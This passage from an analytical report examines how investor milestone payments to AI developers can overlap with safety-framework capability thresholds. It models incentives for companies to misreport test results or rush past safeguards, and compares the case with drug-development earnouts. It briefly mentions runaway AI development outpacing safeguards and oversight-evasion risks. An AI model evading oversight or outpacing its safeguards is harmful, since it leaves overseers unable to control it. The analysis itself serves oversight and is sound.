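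The revision also changed what OpenAI could sell. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI previously would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk. The new rule lets it release a High model once its safeguards are good enough, which made possible payments that depend on such a release. Safety experts disagreed about the changes, and several praised OpenAI for publishing the update voluntarily.

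OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company was writing a framework to formalize this. Under such a framework, a threshold that now delays a release could also delay training, which would leave less time to meet a contract's deadline.

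In May 2025, about a week before first applying its security standard to a model, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against some sophisticated insiders. The February 2026 rewrite went further and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Google DeepMind revised its framework twice in 2025, in February and September.

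Company insiders control most of these revisions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend changes to the Preparedness Framework, which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls "a living document". The company's separate legal compliance document gets a formal review at least once a year, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel are among those who can propose updates to it.

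Under Anthropic's policy in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's members are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, and they can elect most of its directors. But the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

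Some of the policies also allow a developer to relax its safeguards in response to a rival's actions. OpenAI may adjust its required safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic had a similar provision in 2025. Its 2026 policy envisages delaying development when Anthropic has a significant lead, which is a weaker promise for a company in a close race. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will not slow frontier development on its own. Google DeepMind presents many of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they achieve less if other developers don't adopt them.

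A rival's release can reduce the burden of crossing a threshold without changing the payment. The reviewer should record the date of each framework and check whether the contract refers to that version or the framework "as amended". In the second case, the developer can change the condition for its own payment by revising its safety policy. A fixed version avoids that problem, but the two triggers may stop coinciding if the policy is later revised.

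### Automated AI research as a product goal and a safety threshold

Developers say openly that they want to automate AI research. In October 2025 Sam Altman set goals of an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, lists building an automated researcher under the first of the company's three main goals. Anthropic makes a similar case to investors in its prospectus. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise.

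The same ability appears in the safety policies because it could speed up AI development beyond people's ability to oversee it. Models have moved quickly towards the thresholds. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated none of its three models High for AI self-improvement. By November 17, GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first of OpenAI's released models to reach High, according to the system card that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, did not. Because this covers only released models, an in-house model may have reached High earlier. A contract that paid on the first model to reach High would have to specify whether in-house models counted.

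Suppose an investor agrees to buy $600 million of a developer's shares once the developer has built "an automated researcher". That phrase is too vague to settle which systems qualify, so the parties add a test. The developer's staff choose ten research questions. The system plans the experiments, runs them and writes up the results without help, and a panel compares its work with the work of the developer's own researchers. The investor pays if the panel finds at least eight of the ten projects as good as the staff's work.

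At OpenAI, a system that passed would probably have exceeded the High threshold, which describes an assistant to human researchers. It would not necessarily have reached Critical, because matching the staff falls short of superhuman ability. But the Safety Advisory Group considers all the evidence, and ten finished research projects would be among the best evidence it had. The tranche and the Critical threshold therefore depend on the same ability, measured differently, and the threshold could require OpenAI to halt development soon after the payment.

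A model can also reach Critical by speeding up AI development. OpenAI's example is a generational improvement in four weeks, which implies that the same improvement would take about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. The developer must sustain that speed for several months, so the safety finding could come long after the investor has paid.

OpenAI's threshold is not precise enough to copy into a contract. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that "superhuman research-scientist" has no stated criterion, although models already surpass people at some narrow research tasks. It adds that outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for biology and cybersecurity but not for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on tests for Critical biology and Critical cybersecurity, but its section on self-improvement tests covers only High. If the investor insisted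 on an independent panel, the contract could have a better test of self-improvement than the safety framework does. The developer would then have to decide whether its safety staff could use the result.

Google DeepMind's automation threshold is close to the tranche's trigger but also includes cost. A system might pass eight projects while using $2 million of computing on work that a human team could do for $200,000. It would trigger the payment without meeting the "similar cost" part of the threshold. If computing later became ten times cheaper, the same system could cross the threshold with no change in its capabilities.

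Anthropic's example is about the pace of progress, which depends on how many copies of the system the developer can run and how good each one is. After passing the contract's test, the developer might spend the $600 million payment on computing, run more copies, and cross the safety threshold as a result.

Small changes to the milestone would give different results:

| What the tranche pays for | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
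|---|---|---|---|
| A strong engineering assistant for every researcher | Same ability as High | Probably below the threshold | Probably below both thresholds |
| A system that matches staff researchers on whole projects | Same ability as Critical, measured differently | Same ability, measured differently | Same ability as automation, measured differently |
| AI progress at twice its earlier pace | Below the speed required for Critical | Nearly the same measure | Nearly the same measure as acceleration |

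The baselines also differ. Anthropic compares progress with 2018–2024, Google DeepMind with 2020–2024, and OpenAI with 2024 alone, so the same progress could meet one company's threshold but not another's.

### A revenue target that depends on a release

Revenue is easier to measure, but a safety decision can still determine whether the developer reaches its target. Suppose an investor will pay a tranche if a developer's revenue reaches $9 billion between July 1 and December 31. The developer's existing products bring in $1.25 billion a month, or $7.5 billion over the period. It plans to release a new model on August 1 and expects the model to add $0.4 billion a month. Five months of sales would bring the total to $9.5 billion.

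The existing products leave a gap of $1.5 billion, which the new model would take 3.75 months to fill. The developer must therefore release the model by about September 8, so it can delay the release by up to 38 days. If the model is likely to cross a cybersecurity threshold, the target is a proxy trigger that depends on a threshold. If the existing products could bring in $9 billion by themselves, the payment trigger and the safety trigger would be unrelated.

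OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical. The hypothetical developer could survive the same delay, with total revenue of about $9.15 billion.

But safeguards can also reduce sales after release. At launch, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and warned that safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. If similar limits cut the hypothetical model's sales by a fifth, the developer would reach about $8.8 billion with the 27-day delay, which is below the target. A reviewer who looks only at the release date would overlook that access restrictions could make the developer miss the payment even if it released the model in time.

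The developer might also cancel the release, as OpenAI did with the Astra model it had planned for October. The developer could not then meet the target unless it had another product to sell. The reviewer should ask the sales team for separate forecasts for a delayed release, restricted access and no release.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers their thresholds for catastrophic risk. These are generally companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The law also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following the framework. A developer that told its investor a model had passed a test, but told the public that the model was nowhere near the matching threshold,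 could therefore be violating this law.

The law lets developers choose their own thresholds. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small next to a $600 million tranche. New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

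European penalties can be much larger. The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define risk levels in measurable terms, decide in advance what they will do at each level, and go ahead with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. Under the code, they should also give risk-assessment staff incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. Paying those staff a bonus when a milestone is passed would be hard to reconcile with that.

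Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. The Commission would have to show that the developer breached the AI Act, and departing from a voluntary code is not automatically a breach.

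These rules do not cover every model that a payment might be tied to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its legal compliance document, applies the company's risk process to models released outside the company. It covers in-house models only in some cases, for risks from getting around oversight. A payment could depend on an automated researcher that is used only in-house, so the parties should check which legal duties apply to it before they rely on the law as a restraint.

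### Whether every contract overlaps

Someone might object that the same reasoning applies to all of a developer's finances. Customers pay for capable models, so all of the developer's revenue depends on capability, and every investment, loan and share option rewards progress towards some safety threshold. On this view, a contract that shares a threshold with a safety policy is just ordinary business with more specific terms.

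The objection is right that a developer with no milestone payments still has strong reasons to build more capable models and release them quickly, and that careful drafting won't remove those reasons. But these general incentives give nobody much reason to care about one particular test result. If each extra percentage point on a test is worth $10 million in future sales, raising the score from 79% to 80% is worth the same as raising it from 80% to 81%.

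In the earlier example, a $600 million tranche was worth about $60 million to the developer after counting the shares it had to give up. Adding a tranche like this that pays at 80% makes the step from 79% to 80% worth about $70 million, while the next step is still worth $10 million. If the safety framework also requires a response at 80%, the extra money depends on the same result that safety staff have to judge. The parties then have a reason to argue over one percentage point, the choice of test questions or whether to run the test again.

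Jumps can also come from outside a contract. News that a developer had built an automated researcher could raise its share price overnight, and the framework can create a sudden cost by requiring new safeguards. A contract can also avoid a large jump by spreading its money over many small steps. If the tranche were split into 60 parts, each worth $1 million to the developer and due at a different score, reaching any one of those scores would add only a tenth of the ordinary value of a percentage point, which is much closer to the market's general incentive to improve scores.

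Reviewers can therefore leave ordinary sales and share ownership off the list of overlaps. They should flag a contract when one disputed test result or delayed release would change whether a large payment falls due.

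## Working out what a shared threshold rewards

When one disputed result determines both a payment and a set of precautions, the developer stands to both gain and lose money from the same finding. A small model shows the direction and strength of these incentives. Let M be the payment's net value to the developer, and let C be the cost of the safeguards and delay that the capability threshold requires.

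For the $600 million tranche in the earlier example, M was about $60 million. C covers engineering, extra computing and lost sales, minus any revenue gained from customers who value the safeguards.

M and C affect how fast the developer works towards the threshold, what it reports after testing an AI model, and whether it rewrites the threshold in its safety framework. In this simplified analysis, the developer knows whether it has crossed the threshold and cares only about money. Real developers also care about avoiding harm, but leaving that out makes it easier to see what the contract itself rewards.

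### What to report

Suppose M is $1.0 billion and C is $0.7 billion (both figures are invented). If the model is above the threshold, an honest developer collects $1.0 billion, spends $0.7 billion and keeps $0.3 billion. If the model is below it, an honest developer collects and spends nothing.

The gain from a false report depends on how many reports there are. Under split reporting, the contract and the safety framework use separate test results, so the developer can tell its investor that the model passed and record under its framework that it did not. Under linked reporting, one certified result counts for both, so the developer must accept both the payment and the precautions or neither. The table shows the gain from a false report over an honest one, in billions of dollars, with C fixed at 0.7.

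| True level of the model | Reporting | False report | Gain in general | Gain if M is 1.0 | Gain if M is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | Split | Pass for the investor, fail under the framework | C | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Above the threshold | Linked | Fail for both | C − M | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Below the threshold | Split | Pass for the investor, fail under the framework | M | 1.0 | 0.5 |
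| Below the threshold | Linked | Pass for both | M − C | 0.3 | −0.2 |

With M at 1.0 and split reporting, a developer above the threshold ends up with 1.0 instead of 0.3 by hiding the result from its safety process. Linked reporting makes this lie unprofitable, because a developer that reports a fail gets 0 instead of the 0.3 it would have earned by reporting honestly. A developer below the threshold can still gain by claiming a pass, but it must then pay for safeguards its model doesn't need, so the lie earns 0.3 instead of the 1.0 it would earn under split reporting.

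With M at 0.5, the payment no longer covers the cost of the precautions. A developer above the threshold loses 0.2 by reporting honestly, so it would rather report a fail to everyone. A developer below the threshold has no reason to exaggerate, since it would also lose 0.2 by reporting a false pass.

Linked reporting therefore reduces the developer's incentive to misreport to the difference between M and C. The developer gains by under-reporting if C is larger, by over-reporting if M is larger, and by neither if the two are equal.

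Over-reporting cheats the investor, who pays for an ability that doesn't exist, though the public gets more protection than it needs. Under-reporting can harm the public by leaving a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. A safety reviewer should therefore worry more about an M smaller than C, and an investor about an M larger than C.

A developer with no milestone contract still saves 0.7 by hiding that its model has crossed the threshold, the same as under split reporting. So a payment that depends on a separate test does not add to the temptation to hide a dangerous ability. A linked payment of 0.5 reduces that temptation to 0.2, and a linked payment of 1.0 removes it.

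Customers' demand for safety is unlikely to remove it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides a language model to competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than the level that would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest less than that level, because it is not fully paid for the benefits its safety work brings to others. C can therefore remain large even after the developer accounts for what it earns from safer models.

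### When a safety finding blocks the payment

Linking helps because a finding that costs C also brings M. Many other payments instead become less likely after a safety finding. In the earlier example of a revenue target, such a finding could delay the release until it was too late to collect the money.

An honest developer in that position spends 0.7 on precautions and loses the payment, for a net of −0.7. If it hides the finding and releases the model on time, it gets 1.0. Hiding therefore gains it 1.7 (M + C), compared with 0.7 if there were no contract. The same $1.0 billion payment that would remove the temptation to under-report in a linked capability test more than doubles it here. A reviewer should therefore find out early whether a safety finding would release the payment or block it.

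An uncertain result can also trigger the precautions without triggering the payment. If a contract pays only on a confirmed pass, the developer would receive nothing during a period like OpenAI's 25 days of precautions with Astra, even though it would already be bearing part of C. If no later test resolved the uncertainty, the developer could bear the full 0.7 and never receive the payment. It would then have as much reason to declare the ability ruled out as a developer with no contract would. Using one report for both the contract and the safety policy prevents this only if an inconclusive result has the same effect under both.

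### Detection and penalties

If a developer lies, it gets caught with probability p and then loses F, which includes fines, damages, repayment and lost business. The expected penalty, p × F, deters the lie when it exceeds what the lie would earn.

Under split reporting, p × F must therefore exceed C when the model is above the threshold and M when it is below. If the chance of detection is 25%, F must be more than $2.8 billion to protect the safety report and more than $4 billion to protect the investor. Under linked reporting, an F of $1.2 billion is enough to deter over-reporting when M is $1 billion, and $0.8 billion is enough to deter under-reporting when M is $0.5 billion.

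Fines alone often fall short of these amounts. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would not offset a gain of $0.7 billion even if detection were certain. The largest European fine for a developer with $20 billion of turnover is $600 million, which would not offset that gain either. It could deter the linked under-reporter, who gains only $0.2 billion, if the chance of detection were above one in three.

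European fines grow with the size of the company. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A developer with turnover of that size could be fined up to about $2.4 billion. The maximum fine would deter a lie worth $0.7 billion if the chance of detection were above 29%.

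F can be much larger than any fine, because investors can sue for fraud and customers can leave. The chance of detection is harder to raise. If a developer tests its model half-heartedly, the result looks much like an honest fail, and outsiders may be unable to tell the difference. Linked reporting could help here as well, because the same document would be checked by investors, who have reason to look for exaggeration, and regulators, who have reason to look for concealment.

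### Countervailing incentives

Economists have studied similar cases, which they call countervailing incentives. *Countervailing Incentives in Adverse Selection Models* (Aguirre and Beitia, 2014) defines these as incentives under which a person with private information may want to overstate or understate it, depending on what the information is. The idea comes from *Countervailing incentives in agency problems* (Lewis and Sappington, 1989), a study of a regulated monopoly.

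In Lewis and Sappington's model, a regulator sets a monopoly's price and arranges a separate payment to the firm. Only the firm knows its costs. Normally it would exaggerate its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, to get better terms. But Lewis and Sappington assume that a firm with a high marginal cost has a low fixed cost, and that the regulator knows this. If the firm exaggerates one cost, it has to understate the other.

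Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, give a simpler version with only two possible firms. In an example with invented numbers, one firm has a marginal cost of $10 and the other $20, but the first firm's fixed cost is $900 million higher. Customers buy 100 million units at $10 and 80 million at $20. The regulator wants to set the price equal to marginal cost and cover the fixed cost with the separate payment.

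If the $10 firm claims to be the $20 firm, it earns an extra $10 on each of 80 million units, or $800 million. But the regulator pays it $900 million less for fixed costs, so it loses $100 million by lying. If the $20 firm claims to be the $10 firm, it gets an extra $900 million for fixed costs but loses $10 on each of 100 million units, so it also ends up $100 million worse off. Both firms therefore tell the truth, and the regulator gets the result it would have chosen with full information.

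This works only while the difference in fixed costs is between $800 million and $1 billion. Below that range the firm exaggerates its marginal cost, and above it the firm understates it. Outside that range, the regulator has to accept worse prices to limit the firm's gain. In the original model, which has many possible cost levels, the best policy also gives the same terms to a group of firms with intermediate costs, although their costs differ. Armstrong and Sappington point out that a regulator may benefit from deliberately creating offsetting incentives, for instance by requiring a technology whose fixed costs are high when its running costs are low.

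Linked reporting applies the same principle, with M and C in place of the two kinds of cost. Paying a developer when it admits that its model is dangerous can offset the cost of admitting it. A penalty also gives the parties some room for error, because honesty pays best whenever M and C differ by less than the expected penalty, p × F. If C is $0.7 billion, F is $1.2 billion and the chance of detection is 25%, the expected penalty is $0.3 billion, so any M between $0.4 billion and $1.0 billion will work.

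The result will probably be less tidy in practice. Lewis and Sappington's regulator chooses the price and the payment together, whereas an investor negotiates M, the developer largely determines C through its own framework, and nobody is responsible for keeping M and C close.

The other reason is that C may depend on the model's true capability. Delaying a more capable model costs more, because customers would have paid more for it. If the precautions cost 0.8 for a model that is truly above the threshold and 0.6 for one that is only reported to be, M would have to be at least 0.8 to prevent under-reporting and at most 0.6 to prevent over-reporting, so no payment can prevent both. At an M of 0.7, each lie earns 0.1, so the parties would still need an expected penalty larger than 0.1.

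### Staged financing and dressed-up results

Research on venture capital explains why a developer might exaggerate to its investor. *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (Cornelli and Yosha, 2003) models an investor who pays for a project in stages and can abandon it between them. The entrepreneur wants the project to continue, so she has a reason to make its short-term results look better than they are. An earlier version, *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (Cornelli and Yosha, 1997), finds that she will always do this when the financing is a simple mixture of debt and shares.

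Their remedy is a security that the investor can convert into shares. If the entrepreneur exaggerates her results, the investor is less likely to abandon the project but more likely to convert, which would give the investor a large part of the company. With suitable terms, the entrepreneur loses more from the conversion than she gains from the exaggeration. The safeguards in a linked contract have a similar effect, since they also place a burden on the person who gives a good report.

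*Financing Constraints, Performance Manipulation, and Founder Replacement* (Laux, 2026) is less encouraging, because founders in its model must also decide how hard to work. A convertible security deters manipulation by reducing the founder's share after a good result, but this also gives her less reason to work for one. The founder gets a payment if the investors replace her, so that she has less to fear from a bad result.

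The founder in his basic model turns out to be either good or bad at managing the company, and investors see only an interim result. A good manager always produces a good result. A bad one can produce a good result by manipulating it, and Laux calculates how much manipulation she will choose:

m = (1 − a) × (B + Y − R) / k

Here m is the chance that a bad manager shows a good result, and 1 − a is the chance that the founder is a bad manager. B is her personal benefit from staying in charge, Y is her pay if she stays and the company does badly, R is her exit payment, and k measures how costly manipulation is. If 1 − a is 0.4, B is $10 million, Y is zero and k is $8 million, then with no exit payment m is 0.4 × 10 / 8, or 50%. An exit payment of $6 million reduces m to 20%, and one of $10 million reduces it to zero.

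A founder who is short of money may not be able to offer investors a contract that gives her a large exit payment, because too little would be left for them. She can then raise capital only on terms that lead her to manipulate the result. Laux shows that the same problem arises when investors decide whether to provide more funding, and that it is worst for companies with little money. He also names AI as a field where outside investors find performance hard to judge, which makes manipulation easier.

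These results concern the investor's side of the contract, where the danger is over-reporting. They suggest that a developer running out of cash would have a large M and strong reasons to claim a pass. Under linked reporting, the same need for money would make it less likely to hide a real pass. But Laux's objection to convertible securities also applies to C. An honest developer that must pay for safeguards keeps $0.3 billion of a $1.0 billion payment, so it has less reason to reach the milestone. The investor might see this as a defect, while a safety reviewer might welcome it.

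### Whether to rewrite the threshold

A developer can also avoid C without a false report by raising the capability threshold in its framework until the model falls below it. If the contract has its own fixed milestone, the developer still collects M. The gain is 0.7, the same as from hiding the result under split reporting. Publication makes this change easy to detect, but the law may allow it, as California's does. The remaining deterrents are the board and the company's reputation.

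If the contract refers to the framework as amended, raising the threshold also postpones the payment, and the arithmetic is the same as for linked reporting. The developer would lose 0.3 by raising the threshold when M is 1.0 and gain 0.2 when M is 0.5. It could also lower the threshold to collect the money sooner, which would gain it 0.3 when M is 1.0.

This balance can fail once the investor has paid. Suppose C consists of $50 million a month for 14 months, and the $1.0 billion arrives after the first month. If the developer raises its threshold at the end of the second month, it avoids 12 months of costs and saves $600 million, even though it has reported honestly throughout. A linked contract therefore needs some way to keep the precautions in place after the payment.

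Frameworks change quickly enough for this to matter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24, *Version 3.1* (2026) on April 2, and *Version 3.4* (2026) on July 8. The version numbers don't show whether any threshold became weaker. A critical blog post, techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, says that version 3.0 dropped a 2023 promise to pause development if safety fell behind, and replaced it with goals that the company grades itself. No public evidence connects that change to a milestone payment, and a company competing with several rivals would have other reasons to make it.

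### How fast to reach the threshold

Deadlines create a problem that honest reporting doesn't solve. Suppose a developer expects to reach a shared threshold and have its safeguards ready in month 14, so it can release the model immediately. A contract worth $1 billion to the developer expires at the end of month 12. The developer could pass the test in month 12 by moving staff and computing power from safeguards to capability, but its safeguards would then not be ready until month 17.

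If the developer follows its framework, it releases the model three months later than planned. If each month of delay costs $100 million, an invented figure, the developer loses $300 million but still gains a net $700 million by rushing. For five months, it also has a model above the threshold without adequate safeguards. Keeping the model in-house prevents misuse by customers, but someone could still steal it, and the developer's own staff may already be using it.

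Without the deadline, the developer would have little reason to hurry. If its cost of capital is 12% a year, receiving $1.0 billion two months sooner is worth only about $20 million, less than the $300 million cost of rushing. With the deadline, those two months are worth the whole $1.0 billion. Not every dated payment causes a rush. The tranche with an M of $60 million would not be worth rushing for, and a developer that was sure to pass in month 9, or had no chance of passing before month 20, would have no reason to change its plans.

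Linked reporting leaves this decision almost unchanged. The developer passes a real test in month 12 and reports it truthfully, and the safeguards become mandatory as the framework intends. Linking makes the precautions harder to avoid, which reduces the reward for reaching the threshold at all. But a developer that expects to reach it within a few months will have to pay C anyway. The deadline determines only whether it also receives M, so it still gains the full $1.0 billion by reaching the threshold early.

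Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why a bonus for speed can damage other work. In their model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. The worker will do some work without a bonus, but effort on one task makes effort on another harder. Pay rises linearly with measured performance. Under these assumptions, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the bonus for a competing task should be.

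One of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples is a builder who renovates a home. The owner can tell whether the work is finished on time but cannot easily measure care, attention to detail or helpful advice. If the job is worthless without that care, the best contract pays a fixed amount with no bonus for speed, even when the builder doesn't mind financial risk. Any bonus would lead the builder to put all his effort into finishing on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why such bonuses are rare in home renovation but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality. They acknowledge another possible explanation, that homeowners often change their plans, which would make a bonus clause useless.

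An AI developer's capability tests are far from perfect, but it is usually easier to tell whether a model has passed one than whether its safeguards will stop a determined attacker. A payment for passing by a set date therefore resembles the builder's bonus. The comparison is most reliable when the developer has to choose between capability work and safety work. It can hire more engineers, but experienced researchers and computing power are scarce, and safety work such as OpenAI's monitoring in August 2026 uses a lot of computing power.

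The AI case is worse than the builder's in one respect. A homeowner wants both speed and quality, so she has a reason to give up the bonus. An investor may care much less about safeguards, and the people who would suffer from weak ones have no part in the contract. *Incentives in Common Agency* considers a worker who serves several parties with different priorities, and proposes monitoring only under certain conditions. This can make the worker's tasks support one another, but only if his risk aversion falls quickly enough as he grows richer, which would be hard to establish about a company.

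Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should group easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another, with stronger bonuses for the measurable work. This supports the common practice of having a separate safety team, and it is a reason not to pay that team for reaching milestones. But separate teams still share a computing budget, and the executives who divide it may want the payment.

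A developer's models can advance faster than its safeguards even without a deadline. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Companies list many unlikely events in prospectuses, so the warning doesn't show how likely this is, but it does show that Anthropic considers the gap a business risk. A payment tied to a deadline would give the company a reason to accept a larger gap.

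### When an overlap is dangerous, useful or unimportant

People who consider any overlap dangerous are right about deadlines and about payments that a safety finding would block. A deadline is a serious danger only if the developer expects to reach the threshold near it, the payment is worth more to the developer than what it would lose by rushing, and capability work takes resources away from safeguards. The argument about reporting is weaker than it looks, because the developer would want to avoid C even without a contract. Split reporting doesn't change that temptation, but it adds a reason to deceive the investor.

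An overlap can improve honesty only if the same result triggers the payment and the precautions, M is large enough to offset C, and the developer cannot rewrite its framework afterwards. The people who control the report must also be affected by both amounts, a condition that an earnout can fail badly.

A payment for passing a capability threshold offsets the cost of the safeguards it triggers only when the same party receives the payment and bears the cost. Suppose a buyer owes the founders of an acquired AI company $1.0 billion if their model passes, and must then spend $0.7 billion on safeguards. A pass earns the founders the full $1.0 billion and costs the buyer $1.7 billion. If the founders control the test, linking the payment and the safeguards to the same threshold does nothing to discourage them from exaggerating the model's abilities. If the buyer controls it, the link gives the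 buyer a stronger reason to hide a dangerous ability.

Others would say that M is too small to matter beside the rewards of leading the market, which is plausible for the largest developers. A $1.0 billion payment equals about four and a half days of Anthropic's annualised revenue, and less than 1% of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says the company has on hand. A company that can raise money easily and expects to lose to its rivals if it falls behind already has stronger reasons to move fast than any one tranche.

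But in that case C is probably large too, because delay is expensive for a leading developer. If C were $5 billion, a developer with no milestone payment would gain $5 billion by hiding a threshold result, and a linked payment worth $1.0 billion would reduce that gain only to $4 billion. If M is too small to do much harm, it also does little good, and the safety process has to withstand market pressure without help from the contract.

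The argument is much weaker for a small developer that will run out of cash without its next tranche, or for founders whose earnout is worth more than everything else they own. Laux's model predicts the most manipulation among companies that are short of money.

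## What milestone payments have done to decisions in drug development

Drug development is a good place to check these predictions against what companies have done. Drug companies often pay one another when a drug reaches a milestone, and the clinical trials that determine whether a payment is due also give safety regulators evidence of whether the drug works and what harm it does.

### How a drug deal pays by stage

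A small company often discovers a drug and licenses it to a larger one, which runs the later trials. Sometimes the larger company buys the small one outright. Either way, the buyer usually pays something at signing, more as the drug gets through its trials, more again when a regulator approves it, and the rest when yearly sales reach agreed levels. Many licences add a royalty, a percentage of sales.

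The signing payment tends to be small. Goodwin's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), a law firm's survey of licences, puts the median early-stage deal at $470 million. About 3.7% of the value was due at signing (roughly $17 million on a $470 million deal), 33% for development milestones (roughly $155 million) and 64% for sales milestones (roughly $300 million).

Acquisitions can be just as heavily weighted toward later payments. When Eli Lilly bought the drug company Adverum, it paid $3.56 a share at closing, plus a contingent value right worth up to $8.91 a share, according to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles. The later payment depends on regulatory approval and sales, and shareholders receive nothing for passing an intermediate trial.

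The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally expects three phases of trials before it reviews a drug. The average costs and pass rates below come from earlier research cited in *Firm Boundaries and Incentives* (Da Rin, Larson and Testoni, 2025). The payment figures come from SRS Acquiom's (2019) study of acquisitions. The firm represents sellers after a deal closes.

| Stage | What it tests | Cost | Drugs that pass | Median milestone at the end |
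|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Safety, in a small group | $30 million | 52% | $35 million |
| Phase 2 | Dose and effectiveness, in patients | $70 million | 29% | $39 million |
| Phase 3 | Effectiveness and safety, in many more patients | $310 million | 58% | $30 million |
| FDA review | All the evidence | – | 91% | – |

Only about 8% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 get through all four stages.

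Good Phase 2 results can release a payment when Phase 3 begins, and the company also takes those results to the FDA when it plans Phase 3. At the last stage, FDA approval itself triggers the payment. Because the same results serve both purposes, drugs are the closest precedent for a shared threshold. But a good trial result brings a drug company permission to go on as well as money, so the company has no offsetting reason to play down a success. An AI developer whose model passes a test for a dangerous capability gets the money but has to take extra precautions. The two cases are more alike when the news is bad. A drug company that finds a serious side effect may lose both the payment and the drug, much like an AI developer whose safety finding keeps it from reaching a revenue target.

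### How often buyers pay, and how late

The latest SRS Acquiom study covers 466 acquisitions of private life-sciences companies, 342 of them with an earnout, according to Wallen's *2025 Life Sciences M&A Earnout Achievement*. Among the drug and biotechnology deals, 609 milestones had fallen due by mid-2025. Buyers had paid 136 (22%), sellers had missed 443 (73%), and 30 were still pending, according to Fierce Biotech's *Average biopharma biobucks decline, while upfront deal payments rise*. The share paid was 34% in 2021 and has been 22% since 2023.

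Buyers paid $6.5 billion of the $34.8 billion due in milestone payments, or 19%. BioSpace's *Just 9.5% of Life Sciences M&A Milestones Have Been Paid Since 2008* reports a lower figure because it compares payments with all the money promised in life-sciences deals, including money not yet due.

Ordinary scientific failure could produce rates this low, so a low payment rate is poor evidence that a buyer acted in bad faith. Suppose a buyer acquires a company just before Phase 1 and promises one payment for each of the four stages in the table. The chances of payment are 52%, 15%, 9% and 8%, an average of 21%. An honest buyer would therefore pay about as often as the real buyers did. The close match is partly luck, since real deals start at different stages and include sales targets.

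Paid milestones often come soon after closing, because few drugs survive to the later stages. Of the 136 payments, 56 came within two years of closing and eight came after more than seven. The best figures on lateness are from SRS Acquiom's 2019 study, in which the disputed milestones that buyers did pay arrived an average of 3.2 years after closing, compared with 2.2 years for undisputed ones. About 31% of the deals in that study had a dispute, the same share as in the 2025 study. In 2019, 21% of the drug milestones that had fallen due were still pending, based on due dates that SRS Acquiom estimated from what would have been expected at closing.

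SRS Acquiom draws these numbers from its own clients. It sells payment services and shareholder representation for such deals, which its *M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026) advertises, so it benefits when sellers think earnouts are hard to collect. Its counts also don't distinguish drugs that failed from drugs the buyer dropped to save money, a distinction at issue in many sellers' lawsuits.

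### How a milestone changes the decision to continue

Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, give a simple rule for when a manager will start a Phase 2 trial:

p × X − I + b ≥ A

Here p is the chance that the trial succeeds, X is the value of the drug if it does, I is the cost of the trial, and A is what the company could get for the drug by stopping now. The private benefit b is whatever the manager gains from continuing the project, such as a job. Shareholders would prefer a decision that ignores b.

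Suppose X is $200 million, I is $70 million and A is $5 million. Shareholders would want the trial only if its chance of success were at least 37.5%. A manager whose b is $25 million would start it if the chance were at least 25%. If the true chance is 30%, the manager would start a trial that loses $10 million on average, when stopping would have brought in $5 million.

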